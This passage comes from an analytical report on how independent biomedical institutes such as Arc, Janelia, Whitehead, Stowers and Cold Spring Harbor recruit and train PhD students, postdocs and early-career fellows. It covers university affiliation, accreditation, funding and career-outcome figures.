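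A coordinator and a programme manager are a substantial cost for a small institute. Arc offered the coordinator $35 to $44 an hour, or about $73,000 to $92,000 for a full-time year, and the programme manager $117,000 to $145,000. Together, the two salaries would come to $190,000 to $237,000 a year before benefits. The staff do more than look after PhD students, and an institute with one partner university would need fewer of them. But even five students need someone to do this work, so the cost per student is highest when an institute is just starting.

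### What the universities get

Each core investigator is a professor at a partner university, but Arc has promised to pay for their salary and research. The university's students can work in a well-equipped laboratory that the university didn't have to build. When an existing professor moves to Arc, however, their laboratory is in Palo Alto instead of on the university's campus. This matters least to Stanford, which is close by.

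Arc also funds professors who stay at the three universities. These Innovation Investigators each receive $200,000 a year for a renewable five-year term, with no requirement to spend it on a particular project. Arc specifies that they keep their laboratories, jobs and appointments at their home university. They can also use Arc's shared equipment and work with its Technology Centers, the specialist teams that develop research tools.

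Arc chose nine Innovation Investigators in 2023, two in 2024 and seven in 2025. One of the original nine, Jain, has since become a core investigator. The other 17 are on Arc's current list, with ten at Stanford, four at UCSF and three at Berkeley. Two Innovation Investigators in Residence are an exception to the usual arrangement because Arc counts them, along with nine core investigators and three Science Fellows, as leaders of the 14 laboratories it had in late 2025.

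The smaller Ignite awards give a professor $100,000 for an idea that would be hard to fund elsewhere. Arc Institute introduced them in 2023, after receiving more exceptional applications than it had expected to fund through its existing programmes. It gave 11 that year, one in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Stanford faculty received 16 of the 27 awards, UCSF seven and Berkeley four. Four professors received the award in both 2023 and 2025, although Arc describes it as a one-time gift.

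The universities themselves receive something on top of the awards. According to Grantable's *Arc Innovation Investigator Program*, Arc pays indirect costs, a contribution to overheads such as buildings and administration, at a rate it negotiates with each university. These payments don't reduce the investigator's $200,000. Grantable also lists grants from Arc's 2024 tax filing, which came to $11.26 million in total:

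| Purpose | University | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Endowed professorship in prostate cancer research | UCSF | $4 million |
| "University Fellowships" | Stanford | $3.79 million |
| Innovation Investigators | Stanford | $1.33 million |
| Innovation Investigators | UCSF | $1.26 million |
| Innovation Investigators | UC Berkeley | $605,000 |

The fellowship money could be for graduate students. Arc's programme manager also looks after an "Arc Biosciences Fellowship", and Stanford calls its biology PhD programmes "Biosciences", so the two may be connected. If so, Arc was helping to fund Stanford's students on a fairly large scale, but the amount doesn't show how many of them worked at Arc.

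Neither Arc nor the universities present these grants as payment for professorships, and the grants may not affect the departments' decisions. But the money probably creates goodwill, since a department considering an Arc scientist for a faculty post will often include someone whose research Arc supports. An institute that offered no grants or shared equipment might find departments less willing to appoint its scientists. Arc started with more than $650 million in promised donations, according to Stanford, and few new institutes could afford similar support.

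The awards also let Arc get to know people before it hires them. Jain was an Innovation Investigator for about a year before becoming a core investigator. Three other professors won an Ignite award first and the larger grant later. Maya Arce did a PhD at UCSF in the laboratory of Alexander Marson, who had won an Ignite award, and became an Arc Science Fellow in 2025. Arce might well have heard of Arc anyway, but students in dozens of university laboratories now have a supervisor with some connection to it.

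### How many students are at Arc?

Neither Arc nor its partners seem to have published a count of Arc's PhD students. The coordinator's advertisement mentions monthly student socials, so Arc probably had more than two or three students when it had about 100 people. Its later institute-wide totals don't separate students from employees.

Nine core laboratories with 8 to 20 people each would have between 72 and 180 members in total. If each had one PhD student, Arc would have nine, one more than Janelia had in early 2025. If each had two, Arc would have about as many as Janelia had in 2019, with less than a quarter as many laboratories. Arc probably has at least that many, because its investigators have room for students and can recruit from large PhD programmes, but this is a guess.

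There is little evidence yet about how well students do at Arc. Even a student who entered a partner university in 2022, soon after Arc opened, and joined an Arc laboratory a year later would usually finish in 2027 or 2028. Some students of professors who moved to Arc may have finished sooner, but they did part of the PhD elsewhere.

With three partner universities, Arc should have a steadier supply of students than Janelia. If UCSF admitted fewer students one year, investigators with Stanford professorships would barely be affected. But each investigator still depends mostly on one university, and a cut in federal research funding could reduce admissions at all three.

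Distance probably affects students at the partner universities unequally. A Stanford student can rotate at Arc and still get to classes easily. A UCSF student in biomedical sciences is supposed to spend about half of each week on a rotation for ten weeks, while taking courses in San Francisco, roughly 35 miles from Arc. A student who already wants to work at Arc can manage that commute, but an undecided student has a good reason to try a laboratory on campus first.

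| | Janelia | Arc |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Hopkins admits the student, who can name Janelia group leaders in the application | Stanford, UC Berkeley or UCSF admits the student, who chooses a laboratory later |
| Supervision | A Janelia group leader directs the research, and a Hopkins mentor typically chairs the thesis committee | A core investigator on Stanford's Academic Council can be a Stanford student's principal advisor; others can co-advise. Two UCSF programmes limit rotations to their own faculty |
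| Laboratory size | Two to six people besides the group leader in 2006; an average of about five in 2019 | Typically 8 to 20 people |
| Distance | Roughly 65 miles by road from Hopkins | Close to Stanford; roughly 35 miles from UCSF and 40 from UC Berkeley |
| Partner universities | One now; Chicago and Cambridge earlier | Three |
| PhD students | About 19 in 2019; eight in February 2025 | No public count |

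## Affiliation with one university, or a graduate school of one's own

Arc's scientists hold professorships at three universities. Those at the Whitehead Institute for Biomedical Research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, hold them only at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), under a 1982 agreement. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and the Stowers Institute for Medical Research in Kansas City, Missouri, have set up graduate schools that award their own PhDs. Some large European institutes choose their PhD students, or help to choose them, but universities award the degrees.

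### What three universities wanted from Whitehead

Edwin "Jack" Whitehead, the chairman of the Technicon Corporation, spent more than a decade trying to found an institute for basic biomedical research. He wanted it to be self-governing but partnered with a leading research university, according to the Whitehead Institute's *History*. The two aims were hard to combine. In 1980 his preferred partner was Rockefeller University in New York, whose memo *Whitehead Institute and Lew Thomas* (1980) reports that his earlier negotiations had all run into trouble over faculty appointments.

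According to Rockefeller University's *New Possibility for Whitehead Institute* (1980), Whitehead could offer about $5 million a year for running costs, $35 million for construction and a further $100 million for an endowment. But Rockefeller's president, Joshua Lederberg, thought that an institute outside the university's control should have as little formal connection with it as possible. There would be no joint academic structures, and Rockefeller would watch any joint appointments carefully. The loosest arrangement in Rockefeller's *Options for Whitehead Institute* (1980) would put the institute off campus, with Rockefeller doing little more than helping it recruit senior staff for a few months. By August, Whitehead was hinting that he might put the institute under Rockefeller's president and board after all.

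Stanford was willing to have close ties with an independent institute. The terms it sent to Whitehead that October would give Stanford about a quarter of the seats on the institute's board and a joint say in choosing its director (Stanford University, 1980). Other institute scientists could become professors "by courtesy" if a Stanford department voted for them, which would let them supervise graduate students without any formal teaching requirement. Stanford told Whitehead that Stanford graduate students would become a major source of research talent for the institute. It did not expect every institute scientist to hold the title, but a small group of senior staff would have to qualify for it.

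Stanford asked for more in property. The institute would pay no rent on its land for 51 years, but it would have to build space for Stanford's own use, slightly more than a quarter of the project. When the lease ended, which would have been in 2032 if Whitehead had signed in 1981, Stanford would get the land and the buildings.

About a week later, Whitehead met MIT's president, its provost (the chief academic officer) and a professor from its biology department. In a note of the meeting, Whitehead (1980) wrote that the three accepted an independent board and thought one or two seats would be enough for MIT. He offered to house MIT biologists in about a quarter of the building, and they seemed to like the idea. He also complained that 90% of the meeting had been about the institute's site and only 10% about people and research.

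MIT asked for less control over the board than Stanford did. It may not have needed much, because a university that must approve an institute's scientists as professors already has strong influence over the institute.

### The argument over appointments at MIT

The people became the main issue a year later, when MIT's faculty discussed the plan. The Harvard Crimson's *MIT Faculty Debates Proposed Facility* reports that Whitehead would pay for the institute's $20 million building, give it $5 million a year and eventually leave it a $100 million endowment. MIT would receive $7.5 million for unforeseen costs.

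According to The Christian Science Monitor's *In short*, MIT was said to have wanted the money without the institute. Instead, it agreed to give tenured professorships to scientists who would in effect work for someone else. Critics on the faculty asked whether these scientists would get special treatment in tenure decisions and be more loyal to the institute than to MIT. Others thought MIT would endanger its academic integrity by linking itself to a private institute whose founder was reportedly the largest shareholder in the cosmetics company Revlon.

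The concern about tenure was reasonable. A department has an incentive to be generous in granting tenure when someone else is paying for the candidate's laboratory, and it will then have the professor for decades. The concern about loyalty is harder to assess. Most professors probably care more about their own research than about either employer, but a scientist whose budget comes from the institute will presumably put the institute's meetings and committees first.

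Fuller (2024), in *Governance and How to Use It*, recounts the debate from the minutes of MIT's faculty meetings. At a special meeting on 30 September 1981, the president, Paul Gray, told about 90 professors that the decision belonged to the Corporation, MIT's governing board, and not to them. He then suggested a vote to gauge their opinion. They postponed it, partly because absent colleagues had not known there would be a vote.

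Before the next discussion, the critics circulated a resolution urging MIT not to affiliate on the proposed terms and to look for another way to carry out Whitehead's plans. Gray and the provost, Francis Low, wrote to the faculty in support of the agreement, but said they would not want to proceed against the faculty's collective wishes. About 350 people came to the meeting on 18 November. Low explained clarified details of the agreement, and several professors said they had become more favourable to it. The motion against the terms failed, and the faculty then overwhelmingly passed a substitute that supported the affiliation while acknowledging the concerns and risks.

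The Corporation approved the plan in December. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Debates MIT Research Facility* reported that professors at the institute would have tenure both there and at MIT. This gives MIT a real say over appointments, but MIT would presumably still have obligations to these professors if the institute ran out of money.

The institute drew its first faculty from MIT's biology department. That probably helped with both of the critics' main objections, because the department had already judged these scientists and they had worked for MIT. Arc does something similar when it hires people who are already professors at its partner universities.

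It is hard to tell how much the delay mattered. The administration won the vote by a wide margin, but it might not have in September, when the terms were less clear and many professors felt uninformed. An institute that negotiates only with a university's president could sign an agreement quickly but then face resentment from the departments, which would still decide whether to approve its scientists as professors.

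### How students reach the Whitehead Institute now

Students who want to work at the Whitehead Institute apply to MIT. The institute's senior scientists, called members, hold MIT faculty positions, and its graduate students earn their degrees through MIT's Department of Biology, according to MIT's *Whitehead Institute for Biomedical Research*. The department's *Prospective Students* says that students will choose a laboratory based on what interests them most, even if they have no experience in the area. Most students take five and a half to six years to finish.

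The institute therefore has no more control over admissions or courses than any other group of MIT biology professors. It competes with the rest of the department for students, but it is better placed to attract them than Janelia or Arc. It is in Kendall Square, beside the MIT campus, so a first-year student can attend a lecture and run an experiment in the same morning. MIT undergraduates also do research there, and some of them will later look for a PhD laboratory.

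With only one partner university, the institute avoids the complications Arc faces when a student and supervisor belong to different universities. But a scientist whom MIT turns down has no other partner university to try, and if the biology department admitted fewer students, it would affect every laboratory at the institute.

Kong (2002), in *Establishing a successful biomedical research institute*, counts affiliation with a top university among the reasons for the Whitehead Institute's success. The others include good scientists, a large endowment and a location among other biomedical laboratories. These are all plausible, but Kong's study, an MIT business-school thesis, covers one successful institute, so it can't show how much each contributed. The affiliation probably helped to attract the scientists.

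### Institutes that recruit students for someone else's degree

The Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical institute in London that does not award degrees, takes 50 PhD students a year, according to King's College London, one of its three partner universities. The others are Imperial College London and University College London. Five of the 50 are doctors on a shorter version of the programme. FEBS Network's *The Francis Crick Institute PhD studentships* counts about 200 students on four-year PhDs, which is consistent with an intake of 50 a year.

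Unlike students at the Whitehead Institute, applicants apply directly to the Crick through its own recruitment system, as Imperial College London's *PhD programme* explains. Those who get a place register with one of the universities for the whole of the PhD. The Crick runs the competition for places, though the university must presumably be satisfied that applicants qualify.

In return, the universities gain shared students and research links with the Crick. Some students have both a Crick supervisor and a university supervisor, and normally split their time equally between the two laboratories. Imperial College London says its academics can propose such projects each year. Other students work full time at the Crick and have a secondary supervisor at the university. King's reports that supervising students together has often led researchers to apply for joint grants. A professor who gains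 half of a student's time and a connection with a well-equipped institute may not worry much about who ran the interviews.

The Crick's arrangement would be harder to copy in the United States, where students usually choose a laboratory only after rotations. The Crick can match students with projects when it admits them, much as HHMI originally planned to do at Janelia.

According to the British Neuroscience Association's *PhD studentships*, which advertises the Crick's PhD programme, 56% of its graduates continue in scientific research. It is hard to judge the Crick by this figure without a comparison with similar students elsewhere, and many of the other 44% may have wanted to leave research.

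The Max Planck Society, which runs research institutes across Germany, trains many more. Its institutes have almost 4,000 doctoral students, according to the society's *The path to a doctorate*, and universities award all their degrees. About a third of the students belong to International Max Planck Research Schools, which the society runs jointly with universities. There were 68 of these schools in January 2024, according to the society's *A state-of-the-art degree in research*, so they would average roughly 20 students each. One that opened recently in Magdeburg started with 14 (Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, 2026).

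The Max Planck Society launched its International Max Planck Research Schools in 2000. According to Physics Today's *Max Planck Society Launches International PhD Programs* (2001), the society hoped to slow the loss of scientists to other countries, make up for falling science enrolments and bring its institutes closer to the universities. The society's *Guidelines for the International Max Planck Research Schools (IMPRS)* (2017) describe the collaboration with universities as close and equal. This gives the institutes less freedom than the Crick seems to have, but it gives the universities a role beyond awarding degrees.

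Janelia's small number of students is therefore not an inevitable result of lacking degree-granting authority. The Crick also lacks it, but takes nearly twice as many students each year as Janelia graduated in more than 15 years.

### Stowers tried a British university first

Before it had its own graduate school, the Stowers Institute in Kansas City adopted a European arrangement. From 2006, PhD students worked in its laboratories while registered with the Open University, a British university. According to the institute's *Affiliated Research Centre of the Open University*, the Open University's procedures governed the students' progress and assessment, and the programme had to meet British quality requirements. More than 30 students earned degrees this way before the programme ended in 2025.

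This might appeal to an institute with good laboratories and no willing university nearby. A partner university's distance also matters much less when students don't have to spend a year there. But the programme was meant for people who already had advanced, specialised knowledge and were ready for full-time laboratory work, so it was a poor fit for a new graduate who still needed courses.

Stowers wanted to take such students and teach them in its own way. According to the Stowers Institute's *Built differently*, its leaders wanted a programme that built on the institute's particular strengths, and they divided the teaching into modules. When the Stowers Institute (2011) announced the graduate school in May 2011, it said that its investigators would teach the courses as well as supervise the research. The first class arrived in the autumn of 2012.

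The school has since produced 30 graduates, according to the Stowers Institute's *Our Grad School*. About as many people earned degrees through the Open University programme, though it started six years earlier. If Stowers had only wanted more PhD students, it might have done just as well by expanding that programme. The main benefit of having its own school was probably control over whom it taught and how.

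### How Stowers got accredited

Stowers took longer to get its graduate school accredited than to open it. The school had been teaching students for nine years when the Higher Learning Commission (2021), an accrediting agency, accredited it in November 2021.

The school had to show that it was an educational institution and not a training scheme inside a laboratory. Stowers had made it a separate organisation with its own board. The review covered the school's articles of incorporation, bylaws and policies, and its formal relationship with the institute, according to the Stowers Institute's *Partners in innovative education*. An accreditor would have good reason to look closely at that relationship, because the institute's scientists are the school's faculty and someone has to be able to protect a student's interests if they conflict with a laboratory's.

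The school brought in outside help in 2020, when its board appointed new members. They included Nora, a neurologist and former university president who had recently worked on accreditation at Harvard (Stowers Institute, 2020). The Higher Learning Commission considered a hearing committee's report and the school's responses, in addition to the usual self-study and evaluators' report.

The Van Andel Institute (2013), a biomedical institute in Grand Rapids, Michigan, said its graduate school had gone from candidacy, the stage before full accreditation, to accreditation in two years instead of the usual four. The school also used faculty from other institutes and universities to advise and evaluate its students. Outside evaluation is a sensible answer to the objection that an institute with its own school would judge its own students without scrutiny, and it costs much less than a formal affiliation.

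Students bear some of the risk while a school waits for accreditation. Students in the first three or four classes at Stowers would have finished before the school was accredited if they took the usual five or six years. California's five-year deadline would have made the wait riskier, because a school that took as long as Stowers would have needed almost all of the extension the state can allow.

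Stowers kept the Open University programme going throughout this period and ended it only after its own school had been accredited. It may have done this just to let registered students finish, but the programme would also have been a useful fallback if the accreditor had refused accreditation. Another institute could plan to keep its affiliated programme for that purpose.

### Cold Spring Harbor had to do it twice

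Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory had long been a place for scientific meetings and teaching when it founded its graduate school in 1998. The laboratory expected the power to grant PhDs to attract some of the world's brightest young people, according to its *Director's Report* (1998). The doctoral programme started in 1999 and had enrolled more than 200 students and awarded more than 130 doctorates by about 2023, according to the laboratory's *CSHL graduate school receives new accreditation*.

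Cold Spring Harbor's intake of 200 students over about 24 years averages eight or nine a year. That is small for a graduate school, but more than Hopkins's neuroscience programme admitted in 2026. The institute can decide for itself whether to admit more.

The school is part of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, which is itself the accredited body, whereas Stowers created a separate institution. This avoids a second board, but presumably also lets an accreditor ask about the finances and management of the whole laboratory.

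For years the laboratory got its accreditation from the New York State Board of Regents, which was convenient because the board also authorises institutions to grant degrees. The New York State Board of Regents (2014) renewed the accreditation for seven years, on condition that the laboratory's annual reports addressed all the review's recommendations.

In 2021 the Regents decided to stop accrediting colleges from May 2023, so the laboratory needed a new accreditor. It chose the New England Commission of Higher Education, a change that the US Department of Education had to approve. The laboratory gave up its old accreditation in a letter dated 1 February, three months before the Regents stopped (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 2023). The New England Commission's *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory* lists the next full evaluation visit for autumn 2027, so the staff will have prepared for two major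 reviews in about five years.

The state also still has a role. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *SBS Catalog 2025* (2025) notes that the New York State Education Department has approved the laboratory's degree programmes. An institute with its own graduate school therefore still depends on outside approval, although neither the state nor an accreditor decides which students it admits.

### Control, speed and the name on the degree

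An institute has the most control when it runs its own graduate school. It chooses the students, designs the courses and can decide which of its scientists may teach. Stowers, for example, counts the directors of its technology centres as graduate faculty, alongside its PIs. An institute with its own school can also hire PIs without considering whether a university department will want them, whereas the Whitehead Institute has to consider this for every new member.

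An institute can gain control over admissions without setting up its own graduate school. The Crick has most of that control because its partner universities are content to register the students it selects, and it needs no accreditation of its own. It still has to work within each university's degree rules, and it would be in difficulty if the universities took back the selection of students.

Which route is faster depends on whether the goal is to start classes or to award fully recognised degrees. Whitehead and MIT went from their first meeting to an agreement in less than two and a half years, and students could then earn MIT degrees with no further approval. But Whitehead had already spent a decade looking for a university. Stowers went from an announcement to a first class in only 16 months, then took another nine years to get accreditation. A new institute with an interested university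 nearby will almost certainly be able to offer fully recognised PhDs sooner through affiliation. Without one, it could negotiate for years and still not reach an agreement.

None of the institutes appears to have measured what its degree is worth to graduates. In biology, a hiring committee will probably care more about a candidate's papers and supervisor than about which institution awarded the degree, and most biologists have heard of Cold Spring Harbor. The first students at a new institute don't have the benefit of such a reputation. The name matters more outside the field, where an employer will recognise MIT but may have to look up a graduate school with eight students a year. An unfamiliar name is therefore most likely to hurt graduates who leave science after the PhD.

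The cost of an in-house school is hard to spread over such small classes. Cold Spring Harbor's school has separate assistant directors for academic programmes and student affairs, and Stowers's has a president. Someone also has to handle admissions, keep records and write reports to the accreditor, whether there are eight new students or 80. The institute also has to pay its students from the first day, whereas Janelia's students get their first-year stipend from Hopkins.

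Teaching may be a bigger burden than administration. Cold Spring Harbor and Stowers are established institutes whose scientists can together teach a reasonable range of biology, but a young institute with ten PIs in a narrow field might have to borrow teachers from a university.

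## Postdocs and independent fellows hired by the institute

Because postdocs already have a PhD, Janelia can hire them without a university's help. This also makes it easier to hire people from other fields. Marcella Noorman did a PhD in mathematics, met Janelia scientists at a summer programme and became a postdoc at Janelia, studying how a fly's small brain keeps track of direction. Noorman presumably had to convince only a group leader, not a PhD programme's admissions committee.

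### What postdocs can miss outside a university

A university postdoc has a university title and can usually find a class to teach and students to supervise. The title probably matters least of these, because hiring committees care more about papers and references. Teaching experience matters more for some jobs. *From goal to outcome*, a study that followed 654 people for ten years after their biomedical PhDs, found that about a third of their tenure-track posts focused on teaching.

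Janelia has few students for its postdocs to teach, so it offers them other ways to learn to teach. An online course covers teaching methods, assessment and the statement of teaching philosophy used in faculty applications. Postdocs who complete it have created courses for their colleagues, including an introduction to neuroscience. Postdocs also often mentor high-school interns and summer undergraduates.

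Janelia has a teaching fellowship that gives its scientists classroom experience. Scientists invited to teach by another institution can get up to $3,000 a year for travel and fees. Postdocs have used the fellowship to teach in South Africa and on summer courses at the Marine Biological Laboratory and Cold Spring Harbor. The experience is useful, but teaching a short summer course to keen students is not much like teaching a semester of introductory biology.

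Arc's postdocs should find it easier to meet students, because PhD students from three universities can work in the same laboratories. One Arc advertisement for a computational postdoc lists mentoring graduate students as a duty.

### Janelia's terms

Janelia appoints postdocs for one year at a time, up to a total of five years. Applicants can contact a group leader or apply for an advertised post at any time of year. The one-year term lets the group leader easily end a bad match, which partly makes up for the lack of a rotation, but it gives the postdoc much less security than a PhD student has.

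Janelia pays for all the research, so postdocs don't write grant applications and have more time for science. They generally can't have outside funding, apart from a few fellowships that they can hold without taking the money. As a result, they may leave without having won a grant, and many universities will expect a new professor to win several.

Janelia tries to fill the gap with coaching. One workshop teaches postdocs to write the page of a grant application that sets out a project's aims, and a professional grants editor gives them detailed comments. A six-week programme prepares a postdoc for the chalk talk, the part of a faculty interview in which candidates describe their research plans at a board and answer questions. Junior postdocs can sit in on practice sessions. Janelia also gives advice on CVs and job applications, and invites scientists who have moved into venture capital, journal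 editing or policy to talk about their careers.

Another institute could easily copy most of this. It needs an editor, some organised group leaders and a few weeks of each postdoc's time, whereas a PhD programme needs a university or an accreditor.

### Do Janelia's postdocs do unusually well?

According to Janelia, approximately 40% of its postdocs have gone on to faculty or group leader positions, compared with a national average of about 10%. Janelia doesn't say how many people it counted, when they left or where it got the national average. The 40% figure may be several years old, since an undated Janelia flyer, apparently from around 2019 or 2020, already gave 41%.

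The 10% looks too low for a fair comparison with Janelia's figure. It resembles national figures for everyone with a recent PhD, many of whom are still postdocs or never wanted to be postdocs. The National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators 2018* reports that in 2015, 5.0% of employed life scientists less than three years past the doctorate had tenured or tenure-track posts. *Predicting academic career outcomes by predoctoral publication record* cites an estimate of 14% for biologists five to six years after the PhD. In *From goal to outcome*, the share was 24% by the tenth year. Janelia's figure covers people who have finished a postdoc, some more than a decade ago, so it should be higher than any figure for new graduates.

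The national figure can be much higher if a different group is counted. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers in 4-year educational institutions* covers all fields in 2023 and shows that 42% of those less than ten years past the doctorate had tenure or were on the tenure track. This figure is no better as a comparison for Janelia, because it leaves out everyone who had gone to work outside these institutions.

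The definition of a faculty position also matters. *Retention, mobility, and successful transition to independence of health sciences postdocs* followed 622 postdocs at the University of Pittsburgh. At the three-year follow-up, 35% had faculty positions and 24% had tenure-track ones. If Janelia counts any faculty job and its national average includes only tenure-track jobs, the difference in definitions explains some of the gap.

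The best comparison is with postdocs from other strong biology institutions. In *Tracking Career Outcomes for Postdoctoral Scholars*, Silva, Des Jarlais and colleagues (2016) traced 1,431 postdocs who left UCSF between 2000 and 2013. They counted professors of all ranks and equivalent posts at research institutes, which seems close to Janelia's "faculty or group leader positions". Their headline figure of 37% covers only people working in the United States who had a PhD and no medical degree. Of those working abroad, 54% had faculty posts. Across the two groups, 515 of 1,228 people (42%) had faculty posts, slightly more than Janelia's figure.

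UCSF's figure may make its outcomes look a little better than they were, because the sample covers about a third of the postdocs who left in those years, all from laboratories connected with federal training grants. But the study gives much more information about whom it counted than Janelia's claim does.

*The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* (Lu, Velten and colleagues, 2023) found a lower figure at the European laboratory. Of 1,315 postdocs who left between 1997 and 2020, 421 (32%) were PIs in 2021. The researchers couldn't find out what another 11% were doing. Without them, the figure would be 36%, and Janelia may well have counted only the people it could trace.

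EMBL's more recent postdocs have had a harder time becoming PIs than those who left before 2005. Of the postdocs who left between 2005 and 2012, 29% were PIs in 2021. Janelia opened in 2006, so all its postdocs have looked for jobs in the harder market, which counts in its favour.

Berkeley Lab, a large research laboratory that also awards no degrees, reported a much lower figure (Berkeley Lab, 2021). It found career information for more than a thousand postdocs who had worked there between 2015 and April 2020. About 34% were in academia, and 53% of those, or about 18% of the total, had faculty positions. But the laboratory counted people soon after they left. A further 21.5% worked for government institutions, mostly as research staff or technical directors, and some of them probably had the career they wanted.

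| Former postdocs of | Who is in the count | Share in faculty or PI posts |
|---|---|---|
| Janelia | Not stated | About 40% |
| UCSF | 1,228 people with a PhD and no medical degree who left in 2000–2013 | 42% |
| University of Pittsburgh | 622 people, at a three-year follow-up | 35% (24% tenure-track) |
| EMBL | 1,315 people who left in 1997–2020 | 32% |
| Berkeley Lab | More than 1,000 people who worked there between 2015 and April 2020 | About 18% |

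Janelia's 40% is therefore good but not extraordinary. The choice of comparison and the selection of strong applicants could together explain the whole gap between 40% and 10%. Silva and colleagues expected UCSF postdocs to do better than the national average because universities hire most of their faculty from a small group of elite institutions. Janelia can attract similar postdocs.

Even with better figures, separating the effects of selection and training is difficult. *Where postdoctoral journeys lead* (2024) used publication and career records to study what happens to postdocs. Physics World's *The secret to academic success* (2025) reported the study's main lesson as the value of publishing a highly cited paper during the postdoc. Janelia's money and equipment probably help people write such papers, but people who would have written one anyway are also more likely to get into Janelia.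 At UCSF, the share of postdocs who got faculty posts ranged from 9% to 93% depending on the supervisor, though the numbers for each supervisor were small.

A more convincing test would compare people who went to Janelia with people who turned down an offer from it, but Janelia doesn't seem to have published such a comparison. The existing figures show no sign that working at Janelia harms the chance of a faculty job, which is some reassurance for a postdoc worried about leaving the university system.

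### Arc's Science Fellows

Arc's Science Fellows are independent fellows, who run their own groups instead of doing a postdoc. At EMBL, people who became PIs did so an average of 6.8 years after their PhD. An Arc fellow could complete the five-year fellowship in that time and apply for faculty jobs with experience of running a laboratory.

Arc Institute's *Arc Science Fellows* describes a five-year appointment with a formal check-in after three years. Fellows can come from any university but must have finished their PhD or medical training within about two years of starting. Arc provides the laboratory and enough money for a team of two to four people. It has planned to hire only one or two fellows in each recent application round.

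Applicants need their own research programme but not a supervisor at Arc. The 2026 application required a three-page research plan, a two-minute video, three important papers and three confidential letters. This selects for people who already know what they want to study, and some excellent new PhDs don't.

Arc Institute's *Science Fellow*, the advertisement for the 2026 round, offers a base salary of $97,000 plus a 10% housing stipend, or $106,700 before any bonus, and a research budget of $300,000 a year. Arc's *Science Fellows Program (principal investigator role for recent PhD graduates)* (2023) offered the same base salary with a research budget of $250,000.

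Even the larger budget can't cover the salaries of four postdocs. Arc pays its postdocs at least $80,000, so two would take up more than half the budget and four would cost at least $320,000. A fellow who wants a team of four will have to hire some less expensive people, such as research assistants, or find more money. According to Grantable, fellows can apply for grants from foundations and the National Institutes of Health.

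PhD students would be an obvious addition to such a team, but a fellow without a university appointment could only co-advise a Stanford student. A student might also reasonably hesitate to join, because a PhD takes longer than the fellowship and the fellow may not know where they will work next.

Arc Institute gives fellows more guidance than a new professor usually gets. When it announced the programme, it promised each fellow a core investigator as a partner and a mentorship committee for all five years. It also offered training in leadership, management, laboratory finances and writing papers and grants. This should help, since a new graduate may never have hired anyone or managed a budget. But a committee can't replace everything a postdoc learns by working in a second laboratory, such as new techniques and a different way of choosing problems.

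Fellows may be able to become core investigators afterwards, according to Grantable, but Arc doesn't promise this. It is too early to tell how well the programme works. Arc planned for the first fellows to start in 2023, so their terms should end in 2028. Even then, there will be only a handful of fellows to judge it by, all chosen because they seemed exceptional.

### Group leaders hired straight from the PhD

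Janelia has given young scientists their own groups for much longer. When the campus opened in 2006, it had a post of fellow, separate from that of group leader, with a five-year appointment and up to two laboratory members. Weir reported that Janelia had filled seven of its 20 fellow positions and 11 of its 24 group leader positions.

By 2019, new group leaders had almost the same terms as those fellows. Rubin and O'Shea reported that Janelia had recruited 20% of its group leaders directly after graduate training, which would be about eight of the 41. They called these recruits successful and planned to hire more, but gave no figures comparing them with other group leaders. Rubin and O'Shea also led the organisations that had hired the recruits.

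Janelia had to look for scientists who could skip a postdoc, because they rarely put themselves forward. An institute that only advertises will probably miss some of the best candidates and hear from more of the confident ones. It could also ask PhD supervisors for names, or invite students to give talks in the last year of their PhD.

Janelia now says that group leaders can come straight from a PhD, without postdoctoral experience. A recent HHMI advertisement for group leaders in computation and theory encourages graduate students to apply. Janelia doesn't seem to have published a newer figure for how many group leaders it has hired without postdoctoral experience.

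A young group leader at Janelia has a clearer future than a fellow at Arc. Under the 2019 terms, someone who passed the five-year review would get another five years and a bigger group. After that, the group leader could compete to move to another institution as an HHMI investigator, with HHMI still paying for the research. Those who didn't succeed would get two years of transitional funding, worth roughly $1.5 million. This funding should make them attractive to a university, and it makes skipping a postdoc much less risky.

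Arc's arrangement is cheaper and easier to end than Janelia's. It also provides mentoring from the start, whereas Janelia expects senior group leaders to mentor junior ones as part of their jobs. A small institute could probably afford a few fellows on Arc's terms but would struggle to match Janelia's, because few institutes can promise someone ten years of funding and then pay for a laboratory elsewhere.

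### Are postdocs getting harder to recruit?

Little direct evidence is available about recruitment in 2025 and 2026. Physics World reported in January 2025 that more than four in ten postdocs leave academia, but that figure is better evidence of what postdocs do next than of how many are applying now.

Postdocs seem more willing to talk about leaving for industry. Jakob Voigts, a group leader at Janelia, told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that senior colleagues had once advised him not to mention industry, but that it is now "normal" for his postdocs to say they might go there. This could mean industry has become more attractive, or just that people have become more honest with their supervisors. Either way, a group leader can't assume a postdoc will accept poor pay in the hope of a professorship.

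Even within one institute, staff scientists can earn much more than postdocs. Arc Institute's *Postdoctoral Researcher, Jain Lab*, a biology post advertised in early 2026, has a minimum salary of $80,000. The exact salary depends on months of postdoctoral experience and isn't negotiable. Arc Institute's *Scientist, Genome Editing Technologies, Hsu Lab* offers a staff scientist $121,250 to $159,500, starting about 50% above the postdoc minimum. HHMI promises "competitive pay" at Janelia but doesn't give figures on its careers page.

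Arc offers the same $80,000 minimum for a computational postdoc shared by the Konermann and Goodarzi laboratories. The job calls for a strong record in genomics and extensive experience with machine-learning software and training models across many computers. Someone with those skills could probably earn far more at a technology company, but Arc may still find good people because the job offers unusual biological data and the freedom to publish.

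Machine-learning researchers have also been less likely to need a postdoc to become professors. According to the National Science Board, 20.8% of employed computer scientists less than three years past the doctorate had tenured or tenure-track posts in 2015, about four times the share in the life sciences. These figures are old and cover all of computer science, but they suggest that an institute can't expect machine-learning graduates to see a postdoc as the normal next step, as biologists do. It may do better to offer them a staff scientist job or a group of their own.

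The supply of new PhDs is likely to shrink in the longer term. The Association of American Universities reports that uncertainty about federal funding has led to a 15% decline in doctoral admissions at major American research universities, and that the United States issued a third fewer visas to international students in 2025. More than half of UCSF's postdocs were on non-resident visas when Silva and colleagues studied them, so a lasting fall in the number of foreign researchers would hurt postdoc recruitment.

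Smaller PhD classes won't affect postdoc recruitment for several years, because a biology student who starts in 2026 will usually finish in 2031 or 2032. In the meantime, if university laboratories lose grants and hire fewer postdocs, more new PhD graduates may apply to institutes with their own money, such as Janelia and Arc.

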